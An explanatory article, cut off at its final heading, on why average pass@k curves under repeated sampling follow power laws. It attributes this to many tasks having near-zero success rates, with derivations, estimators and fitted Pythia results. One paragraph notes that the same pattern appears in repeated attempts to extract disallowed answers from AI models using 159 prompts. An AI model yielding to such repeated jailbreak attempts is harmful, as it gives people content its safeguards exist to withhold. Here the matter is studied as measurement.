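# How tasks with very low success rates shape average benchmark curves

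## What is measured when a model gets many attempts at each task?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to measure an AI model's abilities, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming exercises with tests. A language model writes by sampling, which means it picks each next piece of text at random, according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. The same model can therefore fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. In repeated sampling, the model tries each task hundreds or thousands of times, and a task counts as solved if any attempt works. The share of solved tasks rises with the number of attempts, but when there are already many attempts, it rises far more slowly than the arithmetic for a single task suggests. The usual explanation is that success rates differ enormously between tasks and many are close to zero.

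### One task

The single-attempt success rate, p, is the probability that a given model solves a given task in one attempt. An attempt may be a short answer or a long session of editing files and running programs. A procedure called the verifier then accepts or rejects it. For code, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. For mathematics, it may be an answer key. Verifiers make mistakes, and an accepted attempt that does not solve the task is called a false positive.

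The value of p depends on the model, the task, the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tried different temperatures on a 679-million-parameter version of Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model. The best temperature was 0.2 when the model got one attempt and 0.8 when it got 100, because higher temperatures make the attempts more varied, which helps when only one has to succeed.

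Suppose the attempts are independent: each starts afresh from the same prompt, with no access to the earlier ones. The probability that k attempts all fail is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, and the probability that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Chen and colleagues print three programming tasks for which the 12-billion-parameter Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Putting those rates into the formula gives:

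| Task | p (pass@1) | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every number in a list | 0.9 | ≈ 1 | ≈ 1 | ≈ 1 |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 0.17 | 0.845 | ≈ 1 | ≈ 1 |
| Decode a string whose letters were rotated in groups of three | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 | 0.993 |
| Average of the three | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.798 | 0.998 |

A model with a high pass@k can still be unreliable. Reliability is measured by pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, a Gemini model had a higher pass@8 than an Opus model but a lower pass^8. The Gemini model solved 19 of 25 tasks at least once in eight attempts (76%) but none all eight times (0%). The Opus model solved 17 at least once (68%) and six all eight times (24%).

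### The benchmark average

For a benchmark of N tasks with success rates p₁ to p_N, the average pass@k is the mean of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over the tasks. If the tasks are treated as draws from a wider population, the same quantity is 1 − E[(1 − p)^k], where E is the average over the distribution of p. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) uses this form, and most of the theory starts from it.

Many papers instead use the term coverage, meaning the fraction of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. If each task scores 1 when any attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise, coverage is the mean score. A task's expected score is its probability of at least one success, which is its pass@k, so expected coverage equals the average pass@k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain this equivalence in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* but prefer to speak of success rates, because "coverage"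 suggests that each task either is or is not within a model's reach.

One minus the average pass@k is the failure share, the expected fraction of tasks still unsolved after k attempts. In the table above it falls from 0.642 at one attempt to 0.202 at 100. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, treats this quantity as an "inference loss", by analogy with the error that developers track during training. (In Levi's formulas p stands for the probability of failure, the reverse of the usage here.)

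### Estimating pass@k from a finite number of attempts

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k from counts. The direct way is to make k attempts at every task and count the tasks solved at least once. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual software engineering for agents that operate a computer, reports such counts for its game-building tasks. One model solved 11 of 29 tasks on the first attempt, 17 within two and 18 within three. This method is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the experiment, but it can be noisy, partly because the figure for one attempt makes no use of the second and third.

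Chen and colleagues proposed the estimator that is now standard. Draw n attempts at the task, with n at least as large as k, and count the successes, c. Then compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the probability that k attempts picked at random from the n, without picking any twice, are all failures. Any particular set of k independent attempts fails completely with probability (1 − p)^k, and averaging over all such sets leaves that number unchanged, which is why the estimator is unbiased. With 5 successes in 100 attempts, it gives 0.416 for pass@10.

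Replacing p with the observed rate c/n in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives estimates that are systematically too low. In the same example it gives 0.401, which is a little lower. The reason is easiest to see in the smallest case, where n and k are both 2. If p is 1/2, the true pass@2 is 3/4.

| Successes in 2 attempts | Probability | Observed rate put into the formula | Estimator of Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
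| 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 5/8 | 3/4 |

The error comes from the middle row. One of the two attempts succeeded, so the correct value is 1, but the shortcut gives 3/4. It is equivalent to drawing two attempts with replacement, so the single failure can be drawn twice. Chen and colleagues found that a small shortfall remains even when n is more than five times k. Two groups that draw different numbers of attempts could therefore report different scores for the same model.

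The estimator works only up to k = n, the number of attempts drawn per task. Any figure for a larger k is a forecast and requires an assumption about how p varies between tasks. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) applies the estimator to 256 attempts per problem and reports the curve at several values of k, because pass@1 and success at large k can move in opposite directions.

### Exponential decay and power laws

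The probability of failing a single task on all k attempts, (1 − p)^k, decays exponentially in k because each further attempt multiplies it by the same factor, 1 − p. A quantity follows a power law if it varies as k^(−b) for some fixed b. Doubling k then multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor, 2^(−b), so each successive reduction by that factor takes more additional attempts than the last.

Exponential and power-law failure rates differ greatly at high k. A task with p = 0.01 has a failure probability of 0.37 after 100 attempts and about 0.00004 after 1,000. The power law k^(−0.37) is 0.18 after 100 attempts, 0.078 after 1,000 and 0.033 after 10,000. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) notes that halving an exponential failure rate takes a fixed number of further attempts, whereas halving a power law k^(−b) means multiplying the attempts already made by 2^(1/b). Each halving takes about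 seven more attempts for an exponential with p = 0.1, and 6.5 times as many attempts for a power law with b = 0.37.

Logarithmic axes, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, make it easy to tell exponential decay from a power law. If only the vertical axis is logarithmic, exponential decay is a straight line and a power law flattens out. If both axes are logarithmic, a power law is a straight line with slope −b, and exponential decay bends downwards ever more steeply. Papers on repeated sampling mostly use plots with two logarithmic axes, where a straight line indicates a power law.

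### The experiment that started the subject

Repeated sampling was an established technique well before anyone studied the shape of its curve. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems, Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. The systematic study came in July 2024, when Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, followed the curve over four orders of magnitude. (The title alludes to the monkeys who, typing at random for long enough, would produce any given text.)

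They used five benchmarks. They took 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, which consist of mathematics word problems at school level and above. MiniF2F-MATH supplied 130 problems that require a formal proof in the language Lean, which a proof checker can verify, and CodeContests supplied 140 competitive programming problems. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, made 10,000 independent attempts at every problem from these four benchmarks. In the fifth benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, a model must fix real reported faults in public software projects. Each attempt is a whole session of exchanges with software tools, so they stopped at 250 attempts per problem, using the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct. On MATH and CodeContests they also tested smaller models, including Google's Gemma and the Pythia family, eight research models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

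Coverage rose smoothly almost everywhere, and some of the sharpest gains came from weak models:

| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250) |

The last result beat the best single-attempt system of the time, which solved 43%. Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per problem with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. The exception was Pythia on CodeContests, where none of the eight models solved any problem in 10,000 attempts.

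These gains are only useful to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. Unit tests and proof checkers do that automatically. On GSM8K and MATH, the group computed coverage with the answer key, which a real user would not have. They then tried to pick the right answer without it, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers. As the number of attempts rose from 100 to 10,000, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Average pass@k is therefore an upper bound on the success rate of repeated sampling in practice, and the actual rate can be far lower when answers are hard to check.

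### The fitted curves and the puzzle

Brown and colleagues also looked for a formula. They found that the logarithm of coverage was often close to a power of k, and they fitted the two constants of that relation to each curve. With the signs arranged so that both constants are positive, the form is

−log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b),

where pass@k is the benchmark average and the logarithm is natural. When pass@k is close to 1, −log(pass@k) nearly equals the failure share (for a failure share of 0.10 it is 0.105), so at that end of the curve b is the tail exponent, the power with which the failure share itself falls. Further from 1 the two quantities part company. The fit is not a law of nature either: the curve of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH, for one, departs from it visibly.

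Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the data for seven Pythia models on the 128 MATH problems. The last two columns below are calculated from a and b.

| Model | a | b | Fitted pass@1 | Fitted pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 8.026 | 0.194 | 0.03% | 26% |
| Pythia 160M | 6.591 | 0.280 | 0.14% | 61% |
| Pythia 410M | 5.524 | 0.286 | 0.40% | 67% |
| Pythia 1B | 5.452 | 0.315 | 0.43% | 74% |
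| Pythia 2.8B | 4.104 | 0.336 | 1.7% | 83% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4.255 | 0.348 | 1.4% | 84% |
| Pythia 12B | 4.113 | 0.370 | 1.6% | 87% |

For the 160M model, the measured values were 0.27% and 57%, so the formula is off by a factor of two at the low end and by a few points at the high end. The exponent b nearly doubles from the smallest model to the largest. This fits poorly with Brown and colleagues' observation that, on a logarithmic axis, the curves of one model family look like copies of each other shifted sideways. A pure sideways shift would change a but not b. Either the shapes differ, or the power law holds only roughly over the fitted range and b depends on which part of the curve the attempts reach.

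Even a rough power law is surprising, because −log(pass@k) should fall exponentially for any one task. The probability of failing all k attempts at a task is (1 − p)^k, and once that probability is small, −log(pass@k) is almost equal to it. Schaeffer and colleagues checked each problem in the Pythia data and found this exponential decline, but the average over the same problems, computed from the same attempts, follows a power law.

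Pythia-160M's average success rate in one attempt is 0.27% across 128 problems, and 43% of the problems remained unsolved after 10,000 attempts at each. If every problem had that average success rate, 1,000 attempts at each would solve about 93% of them, and after 10,000 the chance that even one remained unsolved would be less than one in a billion.

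## Why does the average follow a power law when each task improves exponentially?

The calculation for Pythia-160M failed because it gave all 128 problems the same success rate. An average of exponential curves is exponential only if they all decay at the same rate. When the rates differ, the model soon solves most of the tasks with high success rates. The remaining tasks are harder on average, so each further attempt solves a smaller fraction of them.

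A hypothetical benchmark shows how this can produce a power law. Half of its tasks have p = 0.1, a quarter have p = 0.01, an eighth have p = 0.001, and so on. Each tenfold increase in attempts solves roughly one more group of tasks, which roughly halves the failure share, from 0.65 after 10 attempts to 0.33 after 100, 0.16 after 1,000 and 0.08 after 10,000. The failure share therefore follows a power law with b = log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, even though every task improves exponentially.

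### The derivation

Real success rates do not come in neat groups, so the general argument uses a density f(p), a curve whose area between two values of p is the fraction of tasks with success rates in that range. Averaging (1 − p)^k over the tasks gives

failure share = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp.

Suppose that close to zero the density behaves like a power of p,

f(p) ≈ C·p^(b−1),

where C and b are positive constants. Further from zero it can have any shape. Tasks with p above some fixed value δ contribute at most (1 − δ)^k to the failure share, and this shrinks exponentially, so at large k only the density near zero matters.

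The next step is a change of variable, which *More Bang for the Buck* writes out for the failure share. Let z = pk, the number of successes to expect in k attempts. Then p = z/k and dp = dz/k, and the integral becomes

failure share = (1/k) ∫₀ᵏ (1 − z/k)^k f(z/k) dz.

As k grows, (1 − z/k)^k approaches e^(−z). The density f(z/k) approaches C·(z/k)^(b−1), which equals C·z^(b−1)·k^(1−b). Moving the powers of k outside the integral leaves

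failure share ≈ C·k^(−b) ∫₀^∞ z^(b−1) e^(−z) dz = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b).

The remaining integral no longer contains k. It is the gamma function, Γ(b), which is a constant for any given b (Γ(1) = 1, Γ(0.5) ≈ 1.77 and Γ(0.3) ≈ 2.99). The failure share therefore falls as k to the power −b, and b depends only on the density near zero.

The formula also has a simple reading. Integrating the density shows that the fraction of tasks with success rates below a small value x is (C/b)·x^b. Setting x = 1/k and comparing with the result above gives

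failure share ≈ Γ(1 + b) × (fraction of tasks with p below 1/k).

For b between 0 and 1, the factor Γ(1 + b) lies between 0.88 and 1. So the failure share after 1,000 attempts is roughly the fraction of tasks with a success rate below one in a thousand. If that fraction shrinks as a power of the threshold, the failure share shrinks as the same power of 1/k.

### A worked example with b = 0.3

If success rates have density 0.3·p^(−0.7) on the whole interval from 0 to 1, so that b = 0.3, the fraction of tasks with success rates below x is x^0.3. Half of the tasks then have p below 0.1, a quarter have p below 0.01 and an eighth have p below 0.001, while about a fifth have p above 0.5. The mean success rate is 0.3/1.3, or 0.23. The last column of the table shows a benchmark with the same mean in which all tasks are equally hard.

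| Attempts (k) | Fraction of tasks with p below 1/k | Failure share, b = 0.3 | Failure share if every p were 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.225 | less than 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.11 | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.063 | 0.057 | practically 0 |

The two benchmarks have indistinguishable averages at one attempt but very different averages by 100 attempts. Here the approximation C·Γ(b)·k^(−b) is 0.897·k^(−0.3), which is 17% too high at k = 1 but within 2% of the exact value by k = 10.

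In this example, the chance that the next attempt solves a randomly chosen unsolved task is 0.3/(k + 1.3), where k is the number of attempts already made. It starts at 0.23 and drops to 0.027 after 10 attempts, 0.003 after 100 and 0.0003 after 1,000. The chance falls because easier tasks tend to be solved first, not because any task becomes harder. If all tasks had the same p, the chance would stay at p and the unsolved share would decay exponentially. When the chance instead falls as b/k, the unsolved share follows a power law with exponent b.

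### The two theorems and the way back

Schaeffer and colleagues prove a theorem in each direction, both for −log(pass@k), where pass@k is the benchmark average. The sufficiency theorem runs from the density to the curve. Suppose that there are positive constants b, C, θ and δ such that, for all p between 0 and δ,

f(p) = C·p^(b−1) + O(p^(b−1+θ)).

The O term stands for an error no larger than a constant times the power of p in the brackets, which is negligible near zero beside the main term. Then, for large k,

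−log(pass@k) ~ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where the symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1.

The paper's proof follows the derivation above, but one step needs a small repair. The proof splits the integral at p = c/k, where c is a constant, and bounds the discarded part by e^(−c), which does not shrink as k grows. The theorem still holds, because letting c increase slowly with k, for instance as (log k)², makes the discarded part smaller than any power of 1/k.

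Taking the logarithm doesn't change the exponent in the limit of many attempts, but convergence to that limit is slow when b is small. In the worked example, the failure share at k = 10 is 0.44, while −log(pass@10) is 0.58. On logarithmic axes, a straight line through the values of −log(pass@k) at 1 and 10,000 attempts has a slope of −0.35, although the tail exponent is exactly 0.30. A line fitted to −log(pass@k) can therefore overstate b even without noise.

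The necessity theorem runs the other way, from the curve to the density. If −log(pass@k) ~ A·k^(−b) for some positive A and b, then, under regularity conditions,

f(p) ~ (A/Γ(b))·p^(b−1) as p approaches zero.

This direction is harder because averaging smooths out detail, so recovering what was averaged requires an extra assumption. Mathematicians call results of this type Tauberian theorems, and Jovan Karamata published the classical one for integrals of exponentials around 1930. It applies here because the substitution s = −log(1 − p) turns (1 − p)^k into e^(−ks), and s is almost equal to p when p is small. By Karamata's theorem, the failure share behaves like A·k^(−b) at large k exactly when the fraction of tasks with success rates below x behaves like A·x^b/Γ(1 + b) at small x.

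That equivalence concerns the fraction of tasks below a threshold and does not require a density. Going from this fraction to the density requires a regularity condition. Without it, the density can behave like p^(b−1)·(1 + sin(1/p)), suitably scaled, which swings between zero and twice p^(b−1) ever faster as p approaches zero and so never settles down to a constant times p^(b−1). The failure share still follows k^(−b) because the swings cancel in the average.

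Schaeffer and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming a density that is continuous from zero up to some δ. Read literally, this assumption also excludes every case with b below 1, because p^(b−1) then grows without bound as p approaches zero. In a remark after their proof, they offer monotonicity as an alternative. If the density only falls as p increases from zero, the conclusion also holds for b below 1.

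Any real benchmark has a finite number of tasks, so both theorems describe an idealised population. With enough attempts, the task with the lowest nonzero success rate dominates the average, and the curve bends into an exponential. For 128 tasks drawn from the distribution in the worked example, that rate would typically be around one in ten million, so the bend would come after millions of attempts, far more than the 10,000 that Brown and colleagues made.

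### What other distributions give

The power law depends on the shape of the density of task success rates near zero, and other shapes give other curves. Schaeffer and colleagues work through most of the cases in this table.

| Distribution of p across tasks | Failure share at large k | Type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks have the same p | (1 − p)^k | exponential |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1/(k + 1) | power law, b = 1 |
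| Uniform from 0 to a maximum m | about 1/(mk) | power law, b = 1 |
| Any continuous density with a finite value c > 0 at zero | about c/k | power law, b = 1 |
| Beta with parameters α and β | about [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)]·k^(−α) | power law, b = α |
| Uniform from a floor m to 1 | (1 − m)^k/(k + 1) | exponential in the end |
| Density like e^(−c/p) near zero | proportional to k^(−3/4)·e^(−2√(ck)) | faster than any power law |
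| Log-normal | no simple formula | slope steepens without limit |
| A fraction s of tasks has p = 0 | approaches s | flattens out |

The beta distribution is the most common choice in this literature. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1). Near zero the second factor is close to 1, so α replaces b, and at large k, β affects only the height of the curve. The worked example uses α = 0.3 and β = 1. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) also uses this distribution and obtains a power law with exponent α for the logarithm of pass@k.

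The power law appears later when the maximum success rate m is below 1. If success rates are uniform between 0 and 0.01, even the easiest task takes about 100 attempts on average to solve, and the failure share is still 0.95 after 10 attempts. The failure share is close to 1/(mk) only when the number of attempts k is well above 1/m.

The power law eventually breaks down if every task's success rate is above some positive minimum. Without the 13% of tasks that have p below 0.001, the failure share in the worked example is 0.12 after 100 attempts, 0.011 after 1,000 and about two in ten million after 10,000. With those tasks included, it is 0.057 after 10,000 attempts. On logarithmic axes, the curve without them bends gently up to a few hundred attempts and falls steeply after a few thousand.

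A floor is also needed when every power of ten contains the same number of tasks, so that as many have success rates between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1. The density of this distribution is proportional to 1/p, which would correspond to b = 0, and without a floor the total number of tasks would be infinite. If success rates range from one in a million to 1, each tenfold increase in attempts solves about another sixth of all the tasks. The failure share falls linearly with log k until k approaches a million, and then decays exponentially.

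If success rates can be arbitrarily close to zero but their density vanishes very quickly there, the curve falls between an exponential and a power law. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), which uses pass@k curves to study the diversity of a model's attempts, extends the theorem to these cases. If the density near zero is at most a constant times exp(−c/p^a), with c and a positive, the failure share falls at least as fast as exp(−b·k^(a/(1+a))) for some positive constant b. For a = 1, this bound is exp(−b√k), as in the table. Such a curve eventually drops below every power law.

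Neither regime in *Don't Let Gains FADE* covers a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of p follows a bell curve. This distribution arises when many independent factors multiply, so it is a natural candidate for success rates on tasks with many steps. Its density vanishes faster than any power of p as p approaches zero, but more slowly than exp(−c/p^a). A formula in Touchette and Beck's *Asymptotics of superstatistics*, a physics paper about averages of exponentials, implies that the curve keeps getting steeper on logarithmic axes, with its steepness roughly proportional to log k.

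The curve can steepen too slowly to notice. For a log-normal centred on p = 0.01, with a standard deviation of one and a half powers of ten and a cutoff at p = 1, the slope of the failure share is about −0.25 at 100 attempts, −0.5 at 10,000 and −0.8 at a million. Good data covering four orders of magnitude would show the bend, but data covering only one or two would probably look straight. A wider log-normal bends even less. A straight stretch in a measured curve is therefore weak evidence that the tail continues as a power of p below the range the experiment reached.

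### Why b below 1 is the informative part

If the density of success rates has any finite positive value at zero, the failure share eventually falls as 1/k. This requires no special arrangement of the tasks, so a power law on a benchmark is not surprising in itself. The informative finding is that the fitted exponents are well below 1.

Ten times as many attempts cut the failure share to a tenth if b = 1, but only halve it if b = 0.3. For b to be below 1, the density of tasks must grow without bound as the success rate approaches zero. A later section discusses why so many tasks might have very low success rates.

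An exponent of 1 or less also affects how many attempts it takes to solve a task. The mean number of attempts needed is the average of 1/p over the tasks, and *More Bang for the Buck* shows that this average is infinite when b is below 1. In the worked example, the mean is infinite even though the model eventually solves every task, because the few hardest tasks take so many attempts. Taking the reciprocal of the mean success rate, 0.23, would wrongly give a mean of 4.3 attempts.

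In practice there is always a limit on attempts per task. If someone working through the example's tasks gives up on each after 10,000 attempts, the average is about 810 attempts per task, and the 5.7% of tasks left unsolved take up 70% of all attempts. If they instead stay with each task until they solve it, the number of solved tasks grows only as the total number of attempts to the power b. When b = 0.3, doubling the total number of attempts yields 23% more solved tasks.

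As a remedy, *More Bang for the Buck* proposes giving every unsolved task one attempt, removing the tasks that are solved, and repeating. Given a large enough pool of tasks, the number solved then grows in proportion to the number of attempts, whatever b is. The paper proves that, for independent attempts at tasks of unknown difficulty, no other switching interval needs fewer attempts per solved task on average than switching after every attempt. This is because a task with a failed attempt is probably harder than an untried one, which is also why the chance of success falls in the worked example.

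### Evidence from measured success rates

If attempts are independent, the distribution of p determines the average curve at every k. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore argue that this distribution must explain the power law. The shape of the distribution near zero remains an open empirical question.

Brown and colleagues' plots of individual tasks are weaker evidence of exponential decline than they seem. The curves come from the estimator of Chen and colleagues, which uses only the counts of attempts and successes. For c successes in n attempts, it returns a curve close to (1 − c/n)^k when k is much smaller than n, even if the successes came in clusters. The better reason to believe in exponential decline for each task is that Brown and colleagues drew the attempts independently.

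The measured success rates are stronger evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the distribution of p over the 128 problems for the Pythia models and found left tails that look like power laws. They fitted three-parameter distributions, with one parameter setting the maximum of p. This parameter was essential because the highest success rates were typically around 0.01 or 0.1, while the standard distributions extend to 1. They describe the fit as a Kumaraswamy distribution, a close relative of the beta, in the text but as a beta-binomial model in the captions. The discrepancy matters little for the exponent, since both families behave like a power of p near zero.

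The fitted distributions imply exponents close to those that Schaeffer and colleagues got by fitting the average curves directly. This agreement shows that the explanation is internally consistent but does not independently confirm it, because both sets of exponents come from the same attempts.

The theorems also don't apply directly to all of these exponents. They concern values of k so large that the failure share is small, and the smaller Pythia models don't reach that point in the measured range. According to its fitted curve, Pythia 70M still fails 74% of the problems after 10,000 attempts. The fit implies a slope of about −0.09 for the failure share there, less than half as steep as the −0.194 for −log(pass@k). For Pythia 12B, with a fitted failure share of 13%, the two slopes are −0.35 and −0.37. The larger models' exponents therefore reflect the tail exponent fairly directly over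 the measured range. The smallest model's exponent mostly describes how the curve climbs from near-zero success, so it would be risky to read it as a property of the left tail.

A task with a success rate far below 1/10,000 will usually have no successes in 10,000 attempts, and the theorems depend on such rates. Even with unlimited tasks, n attempts per task determine only the first n moments of the distribution of success rates (the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n, where p is a task's success rate). *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) therefore treats the left tail as an assumption about an unobserved distribution.

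Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in a second data set, from repeated attempts to get disallowed answers from several AI models with 159 prompts. Llama 3 8B Instruction Tuned was the exception. Its failure share fell faster than any power law because every prompt succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, which left no tail of very low success rates.

That exception supports the explanation, because the power law disappears where the explanation implies it should. In a summary for lay readers, Schaeffer and colleagues attribute such power laws to "a small number of extremely hard tasks". That description fits the far end of a curve, but at the values of b found for Pythia it understates how common hard tasks are. In the worked example, which has a similar exponent, a quarter of all tasks have success rates below 1%.

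### Levi's parallel model

Levi had already derived a power law from a beta distribution in 2024. He starts with an idealised model that has memorised the right answer to every task but sometimes fails to retrieve it, for instance because it has to get through a sequence of steps. Each task has its own probability of failure, which he draws from a beta distribution with parameters α and β. He models failure where Schaeffer and colleagues model success, so the parameters swap roles. In his version, β controls how many tasks have failure probabilities close to 1, and the failure share falls as k^(−β). He also multiplies pass@k by a constant that sets its highest possible value, to allow for tasks the model never solves.

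Levi fitted this formula to Brown and colleagues' curves for several models on mathematics and coding, and found β around 0.35 and α between 2 and 20. The exponents are in the same range as those for Pythia, although they come from a different formula and from other models as well. The fitted parameters imply a mean single-attempt success rate between about 2% and 15%, before the adjustment for the ceiling.

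Levi also tried the opposite assumption, that all tasks are equally hard but successive attempts at a task are correlated, so each adds less than the one before. The i-th attempt counts as i^(−κ) of an independent attempt, where κ sets how fast the contribution shrinks. If κ = 1, k attempts are worth about log k + 0.58 independent ones. If a single attempt fails with probability q, the failure share is then proportional to q^(log k), which equals k^(−log(1/q)), again a power law. With q = 0.7, the exponent is 0.36.

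Levi reports that the correlated version also approximates the measured curves well at large k, so the average curve alone cannot show whether tasks differ in difficulty or each further attempt helps less. In these experiments the explanation is unequal difficulty, because the attempts were independent and success rates differ between problems. Levi presents the correlated version only as an effective description. It might better describe settings in which an agent sees its earlier failures and tends to repeat them, but the formula (1 − p)^k does not apply there.

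### Older cases of the same effect

Psychologists have encountered the same problem in average curves for learning and forgetting, which often look like power laws because people improve or forget quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Anderson and Tweney (1997), in *Artifactual Power Curves in Forgetting*, showed that averaging exponential forgetting curves with different rates can produce a curve that a power law fits better than an exponential does. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000), in *The Power Law Repealed*, found that exponentials fitted individual learners' practice curves better than power laws did, and that averaging favoured the power law. Proschan (1963), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, explained a similar pattern in reliability engineering. In pooled records from many aeroplanes, the failure rate of air-conditioning systems fell with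 time since the last failure, as if the equipment improved with use, even though each aeroplane's system could have a constant failure rate. The longer an interval had already lasted, the more likely it was to belong to one of the more reliable systems, just as a task still unsolved after many attempts is likely to be one of the harder ones.

The physical version has almost the same mathematics as repeated sampling. Touchette and Beck study systems whose temperature varies from place to place. At each place, probability falls exponentially with energy, at a rate that depends on the local temperature. They show that if the density of these decay rates behaves like a power of the rate near zero, the average over the whole system follows a power law at high energies, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Energy corresponds to the number of attempts, and the decay rate to p.

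The psychologists had to argue about whether an individual's curve was exponential, because people change as they practise a task. A language model with fixed weights that starts each attempt afresh does not change, so the chance that every attempt at a given task fails declines exponentially because of how the experiment is set up. Almost all the uncertainty about repeated sampling is about how p, the success rate per attempt, is distributed across tasks.

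## Which tasks determine the curve at a given number of attempts?

Every task contributes to the benchmark average, but each part of the curve depends mostly on tasks within a narrow range of success rates. This range moves towards zero as the number of attempts grows.

### The tasks a model is about to solve

The chance that a model fails a task on all of its first k attempts is q = (1 − p)^k. Doubling the attempts to 2k lowers this chance to q², so the chance that the model has solved the task rises by q − q². This gain is largest, at 1/4, when q = 1/2. Doubling therefore helps most on tasks that the model had an even chance of solving in the first k attempts. For these tasks, p ≈ (ln 2)/k ≈ 0.69/k.

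| Success rate | Value at k = 1,000 | Solved after k attempts | Solved after 2k | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10/k | 0.01 | 99.995% | practically 100% | 0.005 |
| 3/k | 0.003 | 95.0% | 99.8% | 4.7 |
| 0.69/k | 0.00069 | 50% | 75% | 25 |
| 0.1/k | 0.0001 | 9.5% | 18.1% | 8.6 |
| 0.01/k | 0.00001 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 |

The gain from doubling the attempts falls off much faster as tasks get easier than as they get harder. A task with p = 10/k is almost certainly solved within k attempts, so doubling them adds almost nothing. For a task with p = 0.01/k, doubling the attempts roughly doubles a very small chance of solving it.

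The gain for the whole benchmark also depends on how many tasks there are at each success rate. In the worked example with b = 0.3, tasks with p between 0.1/k and 3/k account for about 90% of the gain from doubling k. At k = 1,000, these are the 11% of tasks with p between 0.0001 and 0.003, so the other 89% have little effect on the curve's slope there.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* uses the same rule of thumb, that a task matters to the failure share at k when k·p is around one. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) find a related band in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, where they ask how to divide a fixed number of attempts between tasks so that a simple estimate of average pass@k is as precise as possible. They show that, if the success rates were known, each task should get attempts in proportion to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)). They conclude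 that attempts should be concentrated on the harder tasks, which is correct for success rates down to p = 1/(2k), where the formula peaks. Below that, the formula assigns fewer attempts as p falls, because such a task will almost certainly still be unsolved after k attempts, whatever its exact success rate.

### The tasks that remain unsolved

Tasks with p far below 1/k add little to the slope of the failure curve, but they count almost fully towards its height. In the worked example, 13% of tasks have success rates below 0.001, and they make up 92% of the tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Half of the unsolved tasks have success rates below about one in 14,000. Another 1,000 attempts at every unsolved task would solve only 19% of them.

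*More Bang for the Buck* derives the distribution of success rates among the tasks still unsolved after n attempts. A task with success rate p remains unsolved with probability (1 − p)^n, so the density among unsolved tasks is the original density multiplied by (1 − p)^n and rescaled to have a total area of 1. When n is large, nearly all the unsolved tasks have success rates close to zero, where the original density is proportional to p^(b−1). Their density is then proportional to p^(b−1)·(1 − p)^n, which is a beta distribution with parameters b and n + 1, and the rest of the original distribution no longer affects it.

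The limit also explains why the curve is straight on logarithmic axes. When success rates are measured in multiples of 1/n, the beta distribution with parameters b and n + 1 approaches a fixed shape as n grows. The tasks left after 10,000 attempts look like those left after 1,000, except that every success rate is a tenth as large. Each doubling of attempts therefore starts with the same mix of success rates, relative to 1/n, and solves the same proportion of the remaining tasks.

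If very low success rates are much rarer than with a power-law tail, the remaining failures come from easier tasks. For a density of success rates p that behaves like exp(−c/p^a) near zero, *Don't Let Gains FADE* finds that the tasks with the most influence after k attempts have p of the order of k^(−1/(1+a)), well above 1/k. With a = 1 and c = 0.01, they lie near p = 0.001 at k = 10,000. The chance of failing all 10,000 attempts at such a task is about one in 22,000. Most of the remaining failures are therefore on tasks where the model was very unlucky, whereas with a power-law tail they are mostly on tasks it was likely to fail.

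### A handful of tasks can carry the end of the curve

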